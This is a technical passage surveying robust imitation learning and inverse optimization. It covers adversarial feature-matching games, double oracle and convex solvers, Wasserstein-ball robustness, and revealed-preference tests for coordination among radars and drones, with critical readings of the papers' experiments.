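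The last two rows matter because Bashiri and colleagues let the learner choose among three policies once the game is solved: its own equilibrium policy, the adversary's, or an optimal policy for w treated as a reward. In this example, the third policy always takes the free route. Only the learner's equilibrium policy comes with the guarantee of 0.533.

Always taking the free route does as well as the robust policy against the adversary's equilibrium policy, with a loss of 0.533. But it does worse against a driver at (0.4, 0.6, 0), who takes a different route on 60% of trips. Finding the policy with the highest generalized entropy and responding optimally to it is therefore not enough, since there may be several optimal responses and some of them do worse against other policies. Grünwald and Dawid describe maximizing the entropy as the major step toward the robust decision, after which the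 learner still has to find the right response.

Suppose the driver follows (0.467, 0.467, 0.067) and the learner copies her policy perfectly. They still take different routes on 56% of trips, because each picks at random. The robust policy lowers this to 53.3%. The 0-1 loss therefore rewards guessing the driver's route correctly, and a learner trained on it can end up less varied than the person it imitates, which a designer may or may not want.

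### When the game has an equilibrium

Both the link to generalized entropy and the reward-like multipliers depend on being able to swap the order of the minimum and the maximum. Bashiri and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which relies on von Neumann's minimax theorem. List the learner's possible strategies and the demonstrator's, and let lᵢⱼ be the loss when the learner uses strategy i and the demonstrator uses strategy j. If both lists are finite and the players randomize with probabilities pᵢ and qⱼ, the expected loss is

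Σᵢ Σⱼ lᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ

The game's payoff is bilinear (linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed), so the game has an equilibrium if the moment set is closed, bounded, convex and nonempty.

In a Markov decision process, the natural strategies are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many, but 10 states and 4 actions already give 4¹⁰, or about a million. Chen and colleagues used the double oracle method, which starts with a few policies and adds more as needed, to avoid writing out the whole table. When the loss is a sum over state-action pairs, it is also bilinear in the two players' occupancy measures, each of which has only 40 entries in this example.

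The moment set must be nonempty, and Bashiri and colleagues meet this requirement by assuming that some policy generated the data. But the averages in a real record also depend on chance, so there may be no policy that matches them exactly. Suppose a feature counts successful merges, and every attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever the driver does. If she attempts one merge per trip and succeeds in 7 of 10 trips, the recorded average is 0.7, but no policy has an expected average of 0.7. The exact moment set is then empty, and the multipliers grow without limit. Allowing a wide enough tolerance around the averages solves the problem.

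Logarithmic loss falls outside the bilinear class because −ln p is not linear in p and has no upper bound. This does not contradict the theory's treatment of maximum entropy IRL as a special case, because the direct proof above establishes the equilibrium for logarithmic loss without using the bilinear condition.

The theory fails for some natural losses, such as the total variation distance between two policies. In the three-route example, a learner who has to commit first does best with the policy halfway along the line, (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), and the adversary can still move to either end and inflict a loss of 0.3. If the adversary has to commit to a policy first, the learner copies it and incurs zero loss. Because the two orders give different values, there is no equilibrium in which the adversary settles on one policy. Generalized entropy doesn't help either, since it is zero for every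 policy.

### Learners with a different body

Chen and colleagues also put embodiment transfer in their title. This is imitation between a learner and a demonstrator with different bodies or dynamics, such as a four-joint robot arm learning from a human arm. A robot without an elbow can't copy actions that bend one. *ADAIL* (2020) observes that people and animals imitate across such differences easily, while standard imitation methods struggle to.

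The demonstrator and learner can have different bodies because only the loss connects the two players' policies. The adversary's policy has to be possible for the demonstrator's body and match the demonstrator's averages, while the learner's policy has to be possible for the learner's body. The equilibrium argument doesn't require the two sets of policies to be the same. When a robot learns from a human, the table of losses lᵢⱼ can have human policies along one side and robot policies along the other, with a different number of each. The game only needs a loss that measures how badly each robot policy imitates each human one, such as the distance between the robot's gripper and the human's hand.

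Logarithmic loss does not allow this freedom, because it depends on the probability the learner assigns to the demonstrator's own trajectory. If the learner cannot follow that trajectory, the probability is zero and the loss is infinite. The learner could instead predict what the human would do, but that prediction would not specify how the robot should move.

The three routes show how much the robust policy then depends on the loss. Suppose the learner is a truck that cannot fit under a bridge on the free route, while the driver it imitates has a car and still pays 0.6 on average. With 0-1 loss, the truck must choose between the middle route, which the driver takes on 0 to 60% of trips, and the expensive one, which she takes on 0 to 30%. The robust policy takes the expensive route two thirds of the time, which guarantees agreement on only 20% of trips. This is a silly way to imitate someone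 who evidently likes cheap routes, and it happens because 0-1 loss treats every mismatch as equally bad.

Now let the loss be the difference between the costs of the two routes. If the truck takes the middle route, its expected loss is 0.4 + 2t, which is at most 1. If it takes the expensive route, the loss is 1.4 for every driver in the moment set, so the truck should always take the middle route.

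In the second case, the designer has supplied the missing knowledge by saying which routes are good substitutes for each other. This is easy with three routes, but it is harder to say which posture of a robot corresponds to which posture of a person. One alternative is to learn the correspondence from data. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) does this with videos of demonstrators that differ in shape and in how they act, and learns reward functions that carry over between bodies. Another alternative is to take the multipliers w as a reward and plan with the learner's own dynamics, which would also send the truck down the middle route. This avoids comparing postures, but it relies on the reward being right in an environment where nobody has tested it.

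All of this assumes that the learner knows its own dynamics. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) drops that assumption and again lets an adversary choose the dynamics, this time from a set around those of the single recorded environment.

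## Solving the feature-matching game: algorithms and test results

We could solve the three-route game by hand because each player had only three choices. With many decisions in a row, the learner needs an algorithm that finds the equilibrium for fixed multipliers w and adjusts w until the adversary's feature expectations match the observed ones. Each adjustment creates a new game to solve, so solving a single game has to be fast.

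### The double oracle method

Chen and colleagues treated each deterministic policy as one strategy. For a fixed w, the game is a table with a row for each of the learner's policies and a column for each of the adversary's. Each cell holds the loss between the two policies plus w · μ for the adversary's policy. A linear program can find the equilibrium if the table is small enough to write down.

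The game is rarely small enough to list every policy. A deterministic policy that can change over time picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states at each of T steps, so each player has |A|^(|S|T) such policies. With 4 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, that is 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. A sixth step multiplies the number by about a million.

The double oracle method builds only the part of the table that it needs:

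1. Give each player a short list of policies, perhaps only one.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game restricted to these lists.
3. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy among all policies, listed or not.
4. Add these responses to the lists and go back to step 2. Stop when neither player gains from a new policy.

*Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) points out that this stopping rule guarantees an equilibrium of the full game. Step 3 is an ordinary planning problem when the loss adds up over time steps. The opponent's strategy determines the expected loss of each state and action at each step, and dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backward from the last step. The adversary also collects the reward w · φ(s, a) at each step.

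In the three-route game, the multiplier on cost is −1/3, so the adversary's payoff is the chance of a mismatch minus a third of the route's cost. If both lists start with only the free route, the adversary's best response is the middle route, with a payoff of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for the expensive route. The learner's best response to that is also the middle route, so both lists now contain two routes. In the equilibrium of this smaller game, the learner takes the free route two thirds of the time, the adversary splits evenly between the two routes, and the payoff is 1/3. The expensive route would also give the adversary exactly 1/3, so neither player gains from adding it. The method therefore stops, having found the learner's robust strategy without listing that route.

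The adversary's strategy is less satisfactory because its average cost is 0.5, while the driver's is 0.6. At this multiplier, the adversary has many equally good strategies, with average costs anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the method happened to stop at the low end. The mismatch of −0.1 suggests changing w, even though w was already correct. If w rises even slightly, the adversary's average cost jumps to 1 and the next adjustment goes the other way. Shrinking the steps eventually makes w converge, but each step requires solving another game.

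### How many rounds it can take

Bashiri and colleagues object that double oracle may need exponentially many rounds, because there may be no equilibrium that mixes only a few policies. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) give an example that amounts to an imitation game. One player writes down k binary digits, and the other wins only by guessing all of them. The equilibrium mixes all 2ᵏ strings, so an exact solution must list them all, although an approximate solution takes far fewer rounds.

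Double oracle can also be slow when the equilibrium is simple. In another of their games, two players each pick a whole number, and the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should pick the largest number allowed. But if the largest number on the lists is 7, the best response is at most 8, so each step of double oracle raises the largest number by at most one. Players enter their numbers in binary, so 20 digits allow numbers up to about a million, and double oracle can take about a million steps to reach the largest.

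These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm do not study feature matching. They report that, in practice, double oracle often converges in tens or hundreds of rounds, even in enormous games.

### From policies to visit probabilities

Bashiri and colleagues avoid listing policies altogether. Let pₜ(s, a) be the probability that the learner is in state s and takes action a at step t, and let qₜ(s, a) be the same for the adversary. These numbers describe a possible policy if they start from the right distribution over states and satisfy the flow constraints

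Σₐ pₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · pₜ(s, a) for every state s′ and step t

In words, the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. If the loss adds up over steps, the game becomes

minimize over w: [the largest value over q of the smallest value over p of Σₜ pₜ · Lqₜ + w · μ(q)] − w · μ̃

where L is a table of losses between pairs of states and actions. The payoff is linear in p and linear in q, and the constraints are linear too. Each player now has |A| · |S| · T unknowns, which is 200 in the example with 10³⁰ policies. A sixth step adds only 40. For stationary policies, which do not change over time, the occupancy measure takes the place of the separate tables for each step and the count falls to |A| · |S|.

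This formulation also weakens the objection to double oracle. A standard result about convex sets implies that a mixture of at most 201 deterministic policies can reproduce any valid set of 200 visit probabilities. So when losses are additive, some equilibrium always mixes a manageable number of policies. In the guessing game, if the loss counts wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect guess, each player can play optimally by choosing at random between all zeros and all ones. Double oracle might still take a long time to find these policies. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proposes a variant that could help, since the bound on its accumulated losses depends on how many strategies the equilibrium uses and not on how many exist.

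### Eliminating the multipliers

The multipliers still require an outer loop. Bashiri and colleagues remove it by adding a penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the expression that w minimizes. For any given q, the best multipliers are then

w = (μ̃ − μ(q)) / λ

and substituting them leaves a single problem for the adversary:

maximize over q: [the smallest value over p of Σₜ pₜ · Lqₜ] − |μ̃ − μ(q)|² / (2λ)

The adversary can now depart from the observed averages, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. With λ = 0.3, the adversary raises the average cost in the three-route game from 0.6 to 0.7, and the formula for w gives (0.6 − 0.7) / 0.3 = −1/3, as before. The learner's loss is 0.567, the same as when the adversary could choose any average between 0.5 and 0.7. With λ = 0.03, the adversary raises the average cost only to 0.61.

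So the penalty works much like a tolerance around the averages. The adversary now has only one optimal average cost, which removes the jumping described above. A solution also exists when no policy matches the record exactly, as with the driver who was lucky in her merges.

The algorithm improves q by gradient steps. In each round, a linear program finds the learner's best response p. The gradient for each state and action is the reward w · φ(s, a) plus the loss the learner would expect if the demonstrator were there. A step in this direction can break the flow constraints, for example by putting a probability of 0.6 on a junction that the adversary reaches only half the time. The algorithm therefore projects q, replacing it with the closest valid set of probabilities, measured by squared differences.

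To compute the projection, the algorithm enforces the flow constraints with multipliers, much as it enforced the feature constraints with w. This leaves a separate problem for each time step, in which the probabilities only have to be nonnegative and sum to 1. The algorithm solves each problem by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero. For example, (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.533, 0.433, 0.033). Sorting the entries shows which ones become zero, so this step is quick, but the algorithm has to repeat it while it adjusts the flow multipliers.

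Bashiri and colleagues say their approach does not require repeatedly solving an inner reinforcement learning problem. This is not quite accurate for the version just described, because the linear program for p is itself a planning problem and the algorithm solves it in every round. Their alternative, which optimizes the dual of that linear program together with q, would avoid the separate planning step.

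### Run times in a gridworld

Bashiri and colleagues compared the two algorithms using the gridworld setup of Chen and colleagues. An agent starts in a random cell and walks to a target, incurring a penalty that depends on the cells it crosses. Its moves sometimes take it to a random neighboring cell instead of the one it chose. The loss was the straight-line distance between the learner and the demonstrator at each step, summed over the walk. Because the demonstrations came from an optimal policy, the experiment tested speed but not robustness.

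| Size | Convex program (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Speedup | Cost, convex program | Cost, double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 | 18.8 | −7.39 | −7.39 |
| 432 | 1.8 | 42.1 | 23.4 | −21.61 | −21.74 |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 | 23.5 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 | 6.2 | −30.1 | −30.1 |
| 3,500 | 496 | 2,020 | 4.1 | −39.2 | −39.1 |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 | 5.6 | −58.7 | −58.9 |

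The convex program was faster than double oracle at every size, and at the largest it took 15 minutes, compared with 83 for double oracle. These times are averages over eight repetitions, and the costs never differ by more than 1%.

These numbers only partly support Bashiri and colleagues' conclusion that their method scales very well. Between sizes 1,024 and 5,500, run time grew by a factor of about 147 for the convex program and 35 for double oracle. The exponential growth that motivated the new method does not appear in this range. The polynomial number of variables protects against bad cases, but the experiment shows only a speedup of 4 to 24 times on ordinary ones.

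The grids may also have been smaller than the sizes suggest. If size means cells times time steps, all six sizes fit a square grid with n cells per side and 2n time steps. For example, 4 × 4 × 8 is 128, and 14 × 14 × 28 is 5,488. On that reading, the largest problem had 196 cells.

### Four losses

The second experiment asked how much the loss matters. Bashiri and colleagues trained stationary policies in the gridworld on 2 to 64 demonstrations, using four different losses:

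- 0-1 loss, which penalizes every mismatch between state-action pairs equally
- action loss, which applies only when the two players take different actions in the same state
- random loss, with penalties drawn from a uniform distribution
- Euclidean loss, the straight-line distance between the two positions

Euclidean loss gave the lowest misprediction rate, which is the share of the learner's actions that differ from the optimal policy's. Training on 0-1 loss gave a higher rate, even though 0-1 loss, like the misprediction rate, counts all wrong actions equally. Euclidean loss probably did better because it includes information about which cells are close together, which the other three losses leave out. That information is valuable when there are only a few demonstrations.

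If we take the definition of action loss literally, it has an obvious weakness in that a learner can lower its loss by avoiding the states the demonstrator is in. A learner that is never in the same state as the demonstrator has zero loss.

Euclidean loss has a subtler problem in the stationary version of the game, because an occupancy measure doesn't include the time of each visit. The loss compares the learner's position at each step with the demonstrator's positions at all steps. Suppose a demonstrator walks along a corridor of ten cells, spending one step in each. Ignoring discounting, a learner that walks beside the demonstrator has an average loss of 3.3 cells, while one that stands still near the middle has an average loss of 2.5. The version with separate probabilities for each step avoids this problem by comparing positions at the same moment. Euclidean loss still performed best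 in the comparison, but a designer who wants a learner to follow a route should probably use the version with separate probabilities.

### Highway driving with noisy demonstrations

The highway test comes closest to testing robustness. The learner drives on a three-lane highway where the other cars all move at a constant speed. It can change lanes and drive at up to four times their speed. The features are the learner's speed, its lane and the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane. The true reward is a nonlinear function of these features, so the linear reward w · φ can only approximate it.

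Bashiri and colleagues compared their method with maximum margin planning, LEARCH, and the projection method of Abbeel and Ng. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior beats every alternative by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs. LEARCH extends this idea to nonlinear rewards, while the projection method matches feature expectations. Besides the misprediction rate, the researchers measured how much less return the learned policy earned than the optimal policy under the true reward. They repeated both measurements on four new random highways.

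The robust method performed very well on both measures, on the original highway and on the new ones. Maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method got worse as the number of demonstrations increased. Bashiri and colleagues explain that more examples make it clearer that the demonstrator is not optimal, which is a problem for methods that assume optimality.

Still, the result is weaker evidence of worst-case protection than it seems. For a fair comparison with methods that produce deterministic policies, Bashiri and colleagues treated the multipliers w from their game as a reward and evaluated the optimal policy for that reward. That policy lacks the worst-case guarantee. They also used a random loss, so the adversary was maximizing a quantity unrelated to good driving. The experiment mainly shows that w was a good estimate of the reward.

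That result is less surprising given that the demonstrations were sampled from a maximum entropy policy, so they contained random noise but no systematic bias. Maximum entropy IRL assumes exactly this kind of noise, so it is the natural baseline, but it was not among the three methods used for comparison.

The commuter's bias would make this method fail too. With 0-1 loss, the game gives the short route a weight of +1 relative to the long one, and this weight has the same wrong sign as the maximum entropy IRL estimate.

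### Beyond small, discrete problems

Both environments were small and discrete, and the learner knew the dynamics. The tables p and q need an entry for every state and action, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or a set of continuous joint angles. Bashiri and colleagues suggest deep neural networks for future work. A network could replace each table, but the payoff would generally not be convex in the network's parameters, so gradient steps could converge to a point other than the equilibrium.

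Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, train a drone to perform a task in an uncertain environment while avoiding unsafe regions. They combine an imitation method that limits how far the learner's own errors carry it from the demonstrated states with a controller that compensates for uncertainty in the environment. Their approach is not designed to handle uncertainty about how the demonstrator would behave in situations the demonstrations do not cover. In the feature-matching game, the adversary chooses that behavior.

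## Wasserstein balls around recorded choices

In the feature-matching game, the adversary must match the recorded averages, even if a faulty sensor produced them. A learner who distrusts the record can instead let the adversary shift the recorded decisions within a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. Much of the work on this problem comes from inverse optimization, a branch of operations research that infers what people are optimizing from the solutions they choose. It usually treats each decision as a separate problem, such as how much to buy at today's prices, with no transitions between states.

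### Replacing the radius with a price

Let ξ̂₁, …, ξ̂_N be the recorded decisions, each a situation and a choice, and let ℓ(w; ξ) be the loss of the reward weights w on a decision ξ. The adversary can move each recorded decision, or split it among several places, as long as the average distance moved is at most ε. It has infinitely many ways to do this, so the learner cannot check them one by one.

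Duality makes the problem manageable by turning the limit into a price. Suppose the adversary can move decisions as far as it likes but pays λ per unit of distance. The recorded decisions then no longer compete for a shared budget, and the adversary can find the best destination for each one separately. The worst-case loss is

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/N) · Σᵢ [largest value over ξ of ℓ(w; ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂ᵢ‖] }

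The worst case cannot exceed this value. An adversary who stays within the radius incurs a penalty of at most λε, so adding λε to its best net gain gives an upper bound on any loss it can cause. Equality holds under mild conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula, which it calls the standard Wasserstein dual, with unequal weights on the outcomes.

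A simpler bound follows if the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, which is the fastest rate at which it can change as a decision moves. At λ = L, moving a decision never gains more than it costs, so the adversary leaves everything in place. The formula then gives

worst-case loss ≤ empirical loss + εL

The bound is exact when the adversary can increase the expected loss at the rate L per unit of distance over the full radius of the ball. This is always possible if the loss is convex and decisions can move without limit. For any λ below L, the adversary could then make the loss minus λ times the distance moved arbitrarily large by moving a decision far enough in the steepest direction, so the minimum is at λ = L. If the decisions must stay in a bounded region, or if the loss flattens out as they move, the bound may be too high.

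If the commuter's two routes are one unit apart, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary relabel 10% of her trips. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with logarithmic loss, relabeling a trip changes its loss by |Δ|, so the learner minimizes the empirical loss plus ε|Δ|. The extra term pulls the estimated reward difference toward zero. At a radius of 0.1, the estimate falls from 0.85 to ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and from 0.2 onward it is exactly zero. It never becomes negative, even at a radius of 0.4, where the ball contains the 30% share she would choose under her long-run reward. The adversary relabels trips to contradict whichever reward the learner is considering, so a wide ball leads the learner to infer equal rewards for the two routes.

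With a different loss, the radius may not affect which reward the learner chooses. Suppose the learner uses suboptimality as the loss and has two candidate rewards, one that favors the short route by one unit and one that favors the long route by one unit. The loss is 0.3 under the first and 0.7 under the second. Relabeling a trip changes the loss by at most 1 under either reward, so a radius of 0.1 raises the losses to 0.4 and 0.8, and the learner still chooses the first. If the bound is exact, the radius affects the choice only when the candidate rewards have different Lipschitz constants.

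### Inverse optimization with imperfect information

The robust version of inverse optimization goes back to *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015). An agent repeatedly sees a signal s, such as a list of prices, and chooses a feasible response x that minimizes a cost. An observer knows which responses are feasible and tries to recover the cost function from N pairs of signals and responses. Ideally the observer would minimize the squared distance between the predicted and actual responses, but this is NP-hard even if all the candidate costs are linear. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore proposed using suboptimality under the candidate cost as the loss.

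For linear costs θ · x, they can compute the worst case exactly. For each recorded pair, the adversary's problem in the dual is to maximize

θ · x − θ · y − λ‖(s, x) − (ŝᵢ, x̂ᵢ)‖

over signals s and feasible responses x and y, where x is the altered response and y is the best alternative. This is a concave function, and the feasible set is convex, so the problem has a dual of its own, which is a minimization. Substituting that dual leaves one finite convex program that finds θ and λ together. With quadratic costs, the adversary has to maximize a function that curves upward and may have many separate peaks. Evaluating the worst case for a single candidate is then NP-hard, even with one recorded decision. For this case they offer a tractable upper bound, which was often exact in their experiments when the radius was not too large.

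They also distinguish noise from bounded rationality. A shopper's receipt may show the wrong quantity, or she may have bought a basket that was good enough without looking for the best one. The two can produce identical data but call for different predictions. To predict what she actually buys, an observer should filter out recording errors but keep her imperfect choices, because she will go on making them. A learner meant to serve the commuter's long-run interests, however, needs to filter out her stops at the bakery, even though they are real and will continue.

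Noise also requires a larger ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove coverage for a radius of at least ε₀ plus a term for sampling error, where ε₀ bounds the Wasserstein distance between the noisy and noise-free distributions. More data shrinks the sampling-error term but not ε₀.

Their cleanest test used linear costs and 10 training examples. The agent picked random responses whose cost was within 1 of the minimum, and the observer tried to predict the optimal responses. The main baseline minimized the same loss with a radius of zero, so only the robustness differed. Across 25 combinations of problem sizes, with the radius chosen by cross-validation, the robust method reduced suboptimality on new signals by 12% to 28%. It reduced squared prediction error by less than 10%, and sometimes not at all.

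When they asked the observer to predict the imperfect responses themselves, the robust method reduced suboptimality by 29% to 60%, but the competing method almost always had a slightly lower prediction error. This test is also harder to interpret because only the robust method was given the level of suboptimality the agent would accept.

In another test, measurement noise often made the recorded responses infeasible. The ball can then be empty, as an exact moment set can, because no distribution over feasible responses is close enough to the record. The best radius was typically the smallest one that made the ball nonempty. All of these errors were random, so the tests provide little evidence about an agent who errs consistently in one direction.

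### Several objectives at once

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2020) extends the approach to people who share the same objectives but weigh them differently. For example, investors all want high returns and low risk, but some tolerate more risk than others. Because each investor's weights are unknown, the learner can predict only the set of Pareto optimal portfolios, not which one an investor will choose. A portfolio is Pareto optimal if no other portfolio does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

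Dong and Zeng's loss is the squared distance from a recorded decision to the nearest Pareto optimal one. They approximate the Pareto optimal set by solving the problem for a fixed list of weights, six in their tests. Because the loss grows faster than the distance a decision is moved, the worst case would be infinite without a limit on the decisions. They therefore assume that feasible decisions have length at most B and recorded ones at most R, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 2(B + R). This constant is the same for every candidate, so the simple bound would add the same amount to each and leave the ranking unchanged. They have to compute the worst case itself to benefit from robustness.

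The method solves a semi-infinite program, which has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each place the adversary could move a recorded decision. The algorithm starts with a few constraints and repeatedly adds the ones its current solution violates most.

In a synthetic problem, the robust method significantly reduced the prediction error, especially when there were few observations. However, Dong and Zeng tried five radii and reported the one with the lowest prediction error. The ordinary method had no radius to tune, so the comparison favors the robust one. In a second test, they inferred the expected returns of four stocks from the portfolios of 20 simulated investors. The robust estimate of the trade-off between risk and return was closer to the true value, although the only noise came from rounding each holding to the nearest thousandth.

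### Utilities from revealed preferences

In *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024) apply this algorithm to a network of radars tracking a target. The target wants to know the radars' objectives. In each period t, its motion sets a vector αₜ, called the probe, and each radar responds with a signal βₜ. The radars coordinate if they maximize a weighted sum of their utilities while keeping the dot product of αₜ and the sum of their signals at or below 1. In economic terms, αₜ is a list of prices, each signal is a basket of goods, and the group has a shared budget of 1.

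The method tests whether any utilities could explain the record, using a multi-agent version of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. For each agent, there must be numbers uₜ and positive numbers mₜ such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ mₜ αₜ · (βₛ − βₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket chosen in period t, and mₜ is the value of a little extra budget in that period. The inequality follows from two facts. A concave utility function lies below its tangent at βₜ, and at an optimum the slope of that tangent is proportional to the prices. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy the inequalities yield a utility function that explains the agent's choices:

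f(β) = the smallest value over t of uₜ + mₜ αₜ · (β − βₜ)

Suppose a shopper has a budget of 1 each week. In the first week, apples cost 0.5 and bread costs 1, and she buys one loaf of bread. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys one bag of apples. In both weeks, she could have bought the other week's basket for half the money. The inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −0.5m₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −0.5m₂, so each basket would have to be better than the other, which is impossible.

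With noisy data, the inequalities usually fail even if the agents are perfectly rational. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore add a slack r to the cost difference:

uₛ − uₜ ≤ mₜ [αₜ · (βₛ − βₜ) + r]

The smallest slack r that works for all agents and periods measures how far the recorded choices are from rationality. For the shopper, it is 0.5, or half her budget. The ordinary estimator uses the uₜ and mₜ that achieve this minimum.

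### The semi-infinite program and the exchange algorithm

The robust estimator looks for numbers that keep the slack small even if the adversary alters the signals. Let ψ contain the values of uₜ and mₜ for all agents, and let h(ψ, B) be the slack that ψ needs to explain a record B of all the signals. The problem is

minimize over ψ the largest value, over Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε, of E[h(ψ, B)] when B follows Q

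The nominal distribution P̂ puts all its probability on a single point, the whole observed record B̂. Duality turns the problem into a semi-infinite program:

minimize λε + v over ψ, λ and v, such that h(ψ, B) − λ · (total distance between B and B̂) ≤ v for every record B

The total distance adds up how far each signal has moved. The exchange algorithm solves the program as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of altered records and any values of ψ, λ and v.
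2. Find the record B that violates the constraint most.
3. Add it to the list and solve the program again using only the records on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest violation is at most a tolerance δ.

With M agents and T periods, Snow and Krishnamurthy bound the number of rounds by a multiple of (1/δ + 1)^(2TM + 2). The exponent is the number of unknowns: two for each agent in each period, plus λ and v. Dong and Zeng's proof of a similar bound shows where this bound comes from. Each new solution satisfies a constraint that earlier ones violated by more than δ, so the solutions must stay a certain distance apart, and the number that fit in a bounded region is limited but grows exponentially with the region's dimension. With 3 agents, 5 periods and δ = 0.1, the expression is 11³², or about 2 × 10³³, and ten periods would roughly square it.

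In practice the algorithm took about 10 rounds on average, and Dong and Zeng's stock example needed only 8, so the bound is a poor guide to typical run times. Each round still takes some computation, because the program in step 3 multiplies the unknown mₜ by λ and v, which makes it nonlinear.

### Can a radius of 0.2 cover the noise?

Snow and Krishnamurthy tested the method on 3 simulated radars over 5 periods, with two numbers in each signal. They added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every number and raised any result below 0.01 to 0.01. The Wasserstein ball had a radius of 0.2. They measured the error as the largest gap between the set of optimal signals under the estimated utilities and the set under the true ones.

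Over 100 runs, the average error rose slightly, from 0.0627 with the ordinary estimator to 0.0687 with the robust one, while the worst-case error fell from 0.9012 to 0.4624. Snow and Krishnamurthy conclude that their algorithm achieves robustness without sacrificing average performance. However, it is unclear what the worst-case figures measure, because they are also averages over the 100 runs and Snow and Krishnamurthy do not say which set of cases each worst case was taken from.

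The ball almost certainly did not contain the noise-free record. Each signal has two independent Gaussian errors with variance 1, which move it by 1.25 on average, so the 15 signals together move by about 19. Raising the low values to 0.01 removes some of this noise, but the total would still be about 11 even if every true signal were zero. A radius of 0.2 allows an average movement of only 0.013 per signal. Snow and Krishnamurthy's definition of the Wasserstein distance combines the errors into a single Euclidean length of 4 to 5, which is still at least 20 times the radius.

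Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it also violates the paper's assumption that the noise has bounded support. This is a smaller problem, because the assumption is used to prove that the semi-infinite program is equivalent to the original one, and cutting off the noise at a very high level would satisfy it without noticeably changing the simulation.

A ball with a radius large enough to cover the noise would probably rule out very little. In this simulation, the budget limits the combined length of the true signals to about 16 on average over the five periods, so the noise is roughly as large as the signals. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) proposes a different set for noisy observations, which contains every noise-free distribution that would be within ε of the record after the noise is added. The radius then only has to cover sampling error, but the learner has to know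 how the noise behaves.

The worst-case error fell even though the ball did not cover the noise, and the Lipschitz constant raises some doubt about whether robustness was responsible. The slack is the largest of several expressions of the form (uₛ − uₜ)/mₜ − αₜ · (βₛ − βₜ). Moving a signal by a distance d changes such an expression by at most d times the length of αₜ, whatever utilities the learner considers. The slack is also convex in the signals. If the signals could grow without limit, the worst case would therefore be the ordinary slack plus the same constant for every ψ, and the robust and ordinary estimators would have the same solutions.

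Snow and Krishnamurthy assume an upper limit on the signals, so the added amount can vary between candidates, but by no more than 0.31 in their simulation. Several candidates can also tie for the smallest slack, because the agent that is hardest to explain determines the slack and the numbers for the other agents are partly free. The algorithm also stops as soon as the violation is below 0.1. The lower worst-case error may therefore depend on which of many nearly equivalent solutions each method returned.

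### Detecting coordination

*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) mainly adds a statistical test of whether agents are coordinating. In its example, a radar now observes a group of drones that pursue their own goals while jointly limiting how precisely the radar can measure them.

The test compares the smallest slack in the noisy record with the slack that noise alone could cause. If the drones coordinate, their true signals satisfy the inequalities with no slack. Adding noise e to the signals changes the cost difference between periods s and t by αₜ · (eₛ − eₜ), so a slack equal to

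Ψ = the largest value of αₜ · (eₜ − eₛ) over all agents and pairs of periods

is always enough. The analyst simulates Ψ many times and rejects coordination if the probability of a value above the observed slack is less than a threshold γ. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the probability of rejecting coordination when it is present is at most γ. They do not give a similar limit on the probability of accepting it when it is absent. The analyst also needs to know the distribution of the noise, whereas the paper motivates the robust estimator by saying that this distribution is generally unknown.

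In simulations with 3 drones and 10 periods, the estimated probability stayed at 1 for coordinating drones at every noise level. For drones that chose their maneuvers at random, it rose as the noise increased, so the test became less able to tell the two groups apart.

Random maneuvers are easy to rule out, though. The paper suggests that the test can also distinguish coordination from independent behavior, but the inequalities don't link one agent's numbers to another's. Drones that each maximize their own utility within their own budget, at the same prices, satisfy all the inequalities without coordinating.

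Passing the test does not even guarantee that the group maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights, although the theorem in both papers states that it does. If a group maximizes such a sum, extra budget must be equally valuable whichever agent spends it, so the ratio m₁/m₂ must be the same for all agents. Suppose the prices of two goods are (1, 1) in the first period and (1, 2) in the second. One agent's basket changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and the other's from (2, 1) to (1, 1). The inequalities require m₁ to be at least 2m₂ for the first agent and at most m₂ for the second. Both agents pass separately, but no fixed weights can explain their choices together, even if prices are rescaled so that the group's budget is 1 in each period. The inequalities do guarantee efficiency within each period if the weights can change between periods.

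The 2025 paper also repeats the estimation experiment with new utilities and several noise levels, again with 3 agents, 5 periods and a radius of 0.2.

| Noise variance | Average error, ordinary | Average error, robust | Worst-case error, ordinary | Worst-case error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
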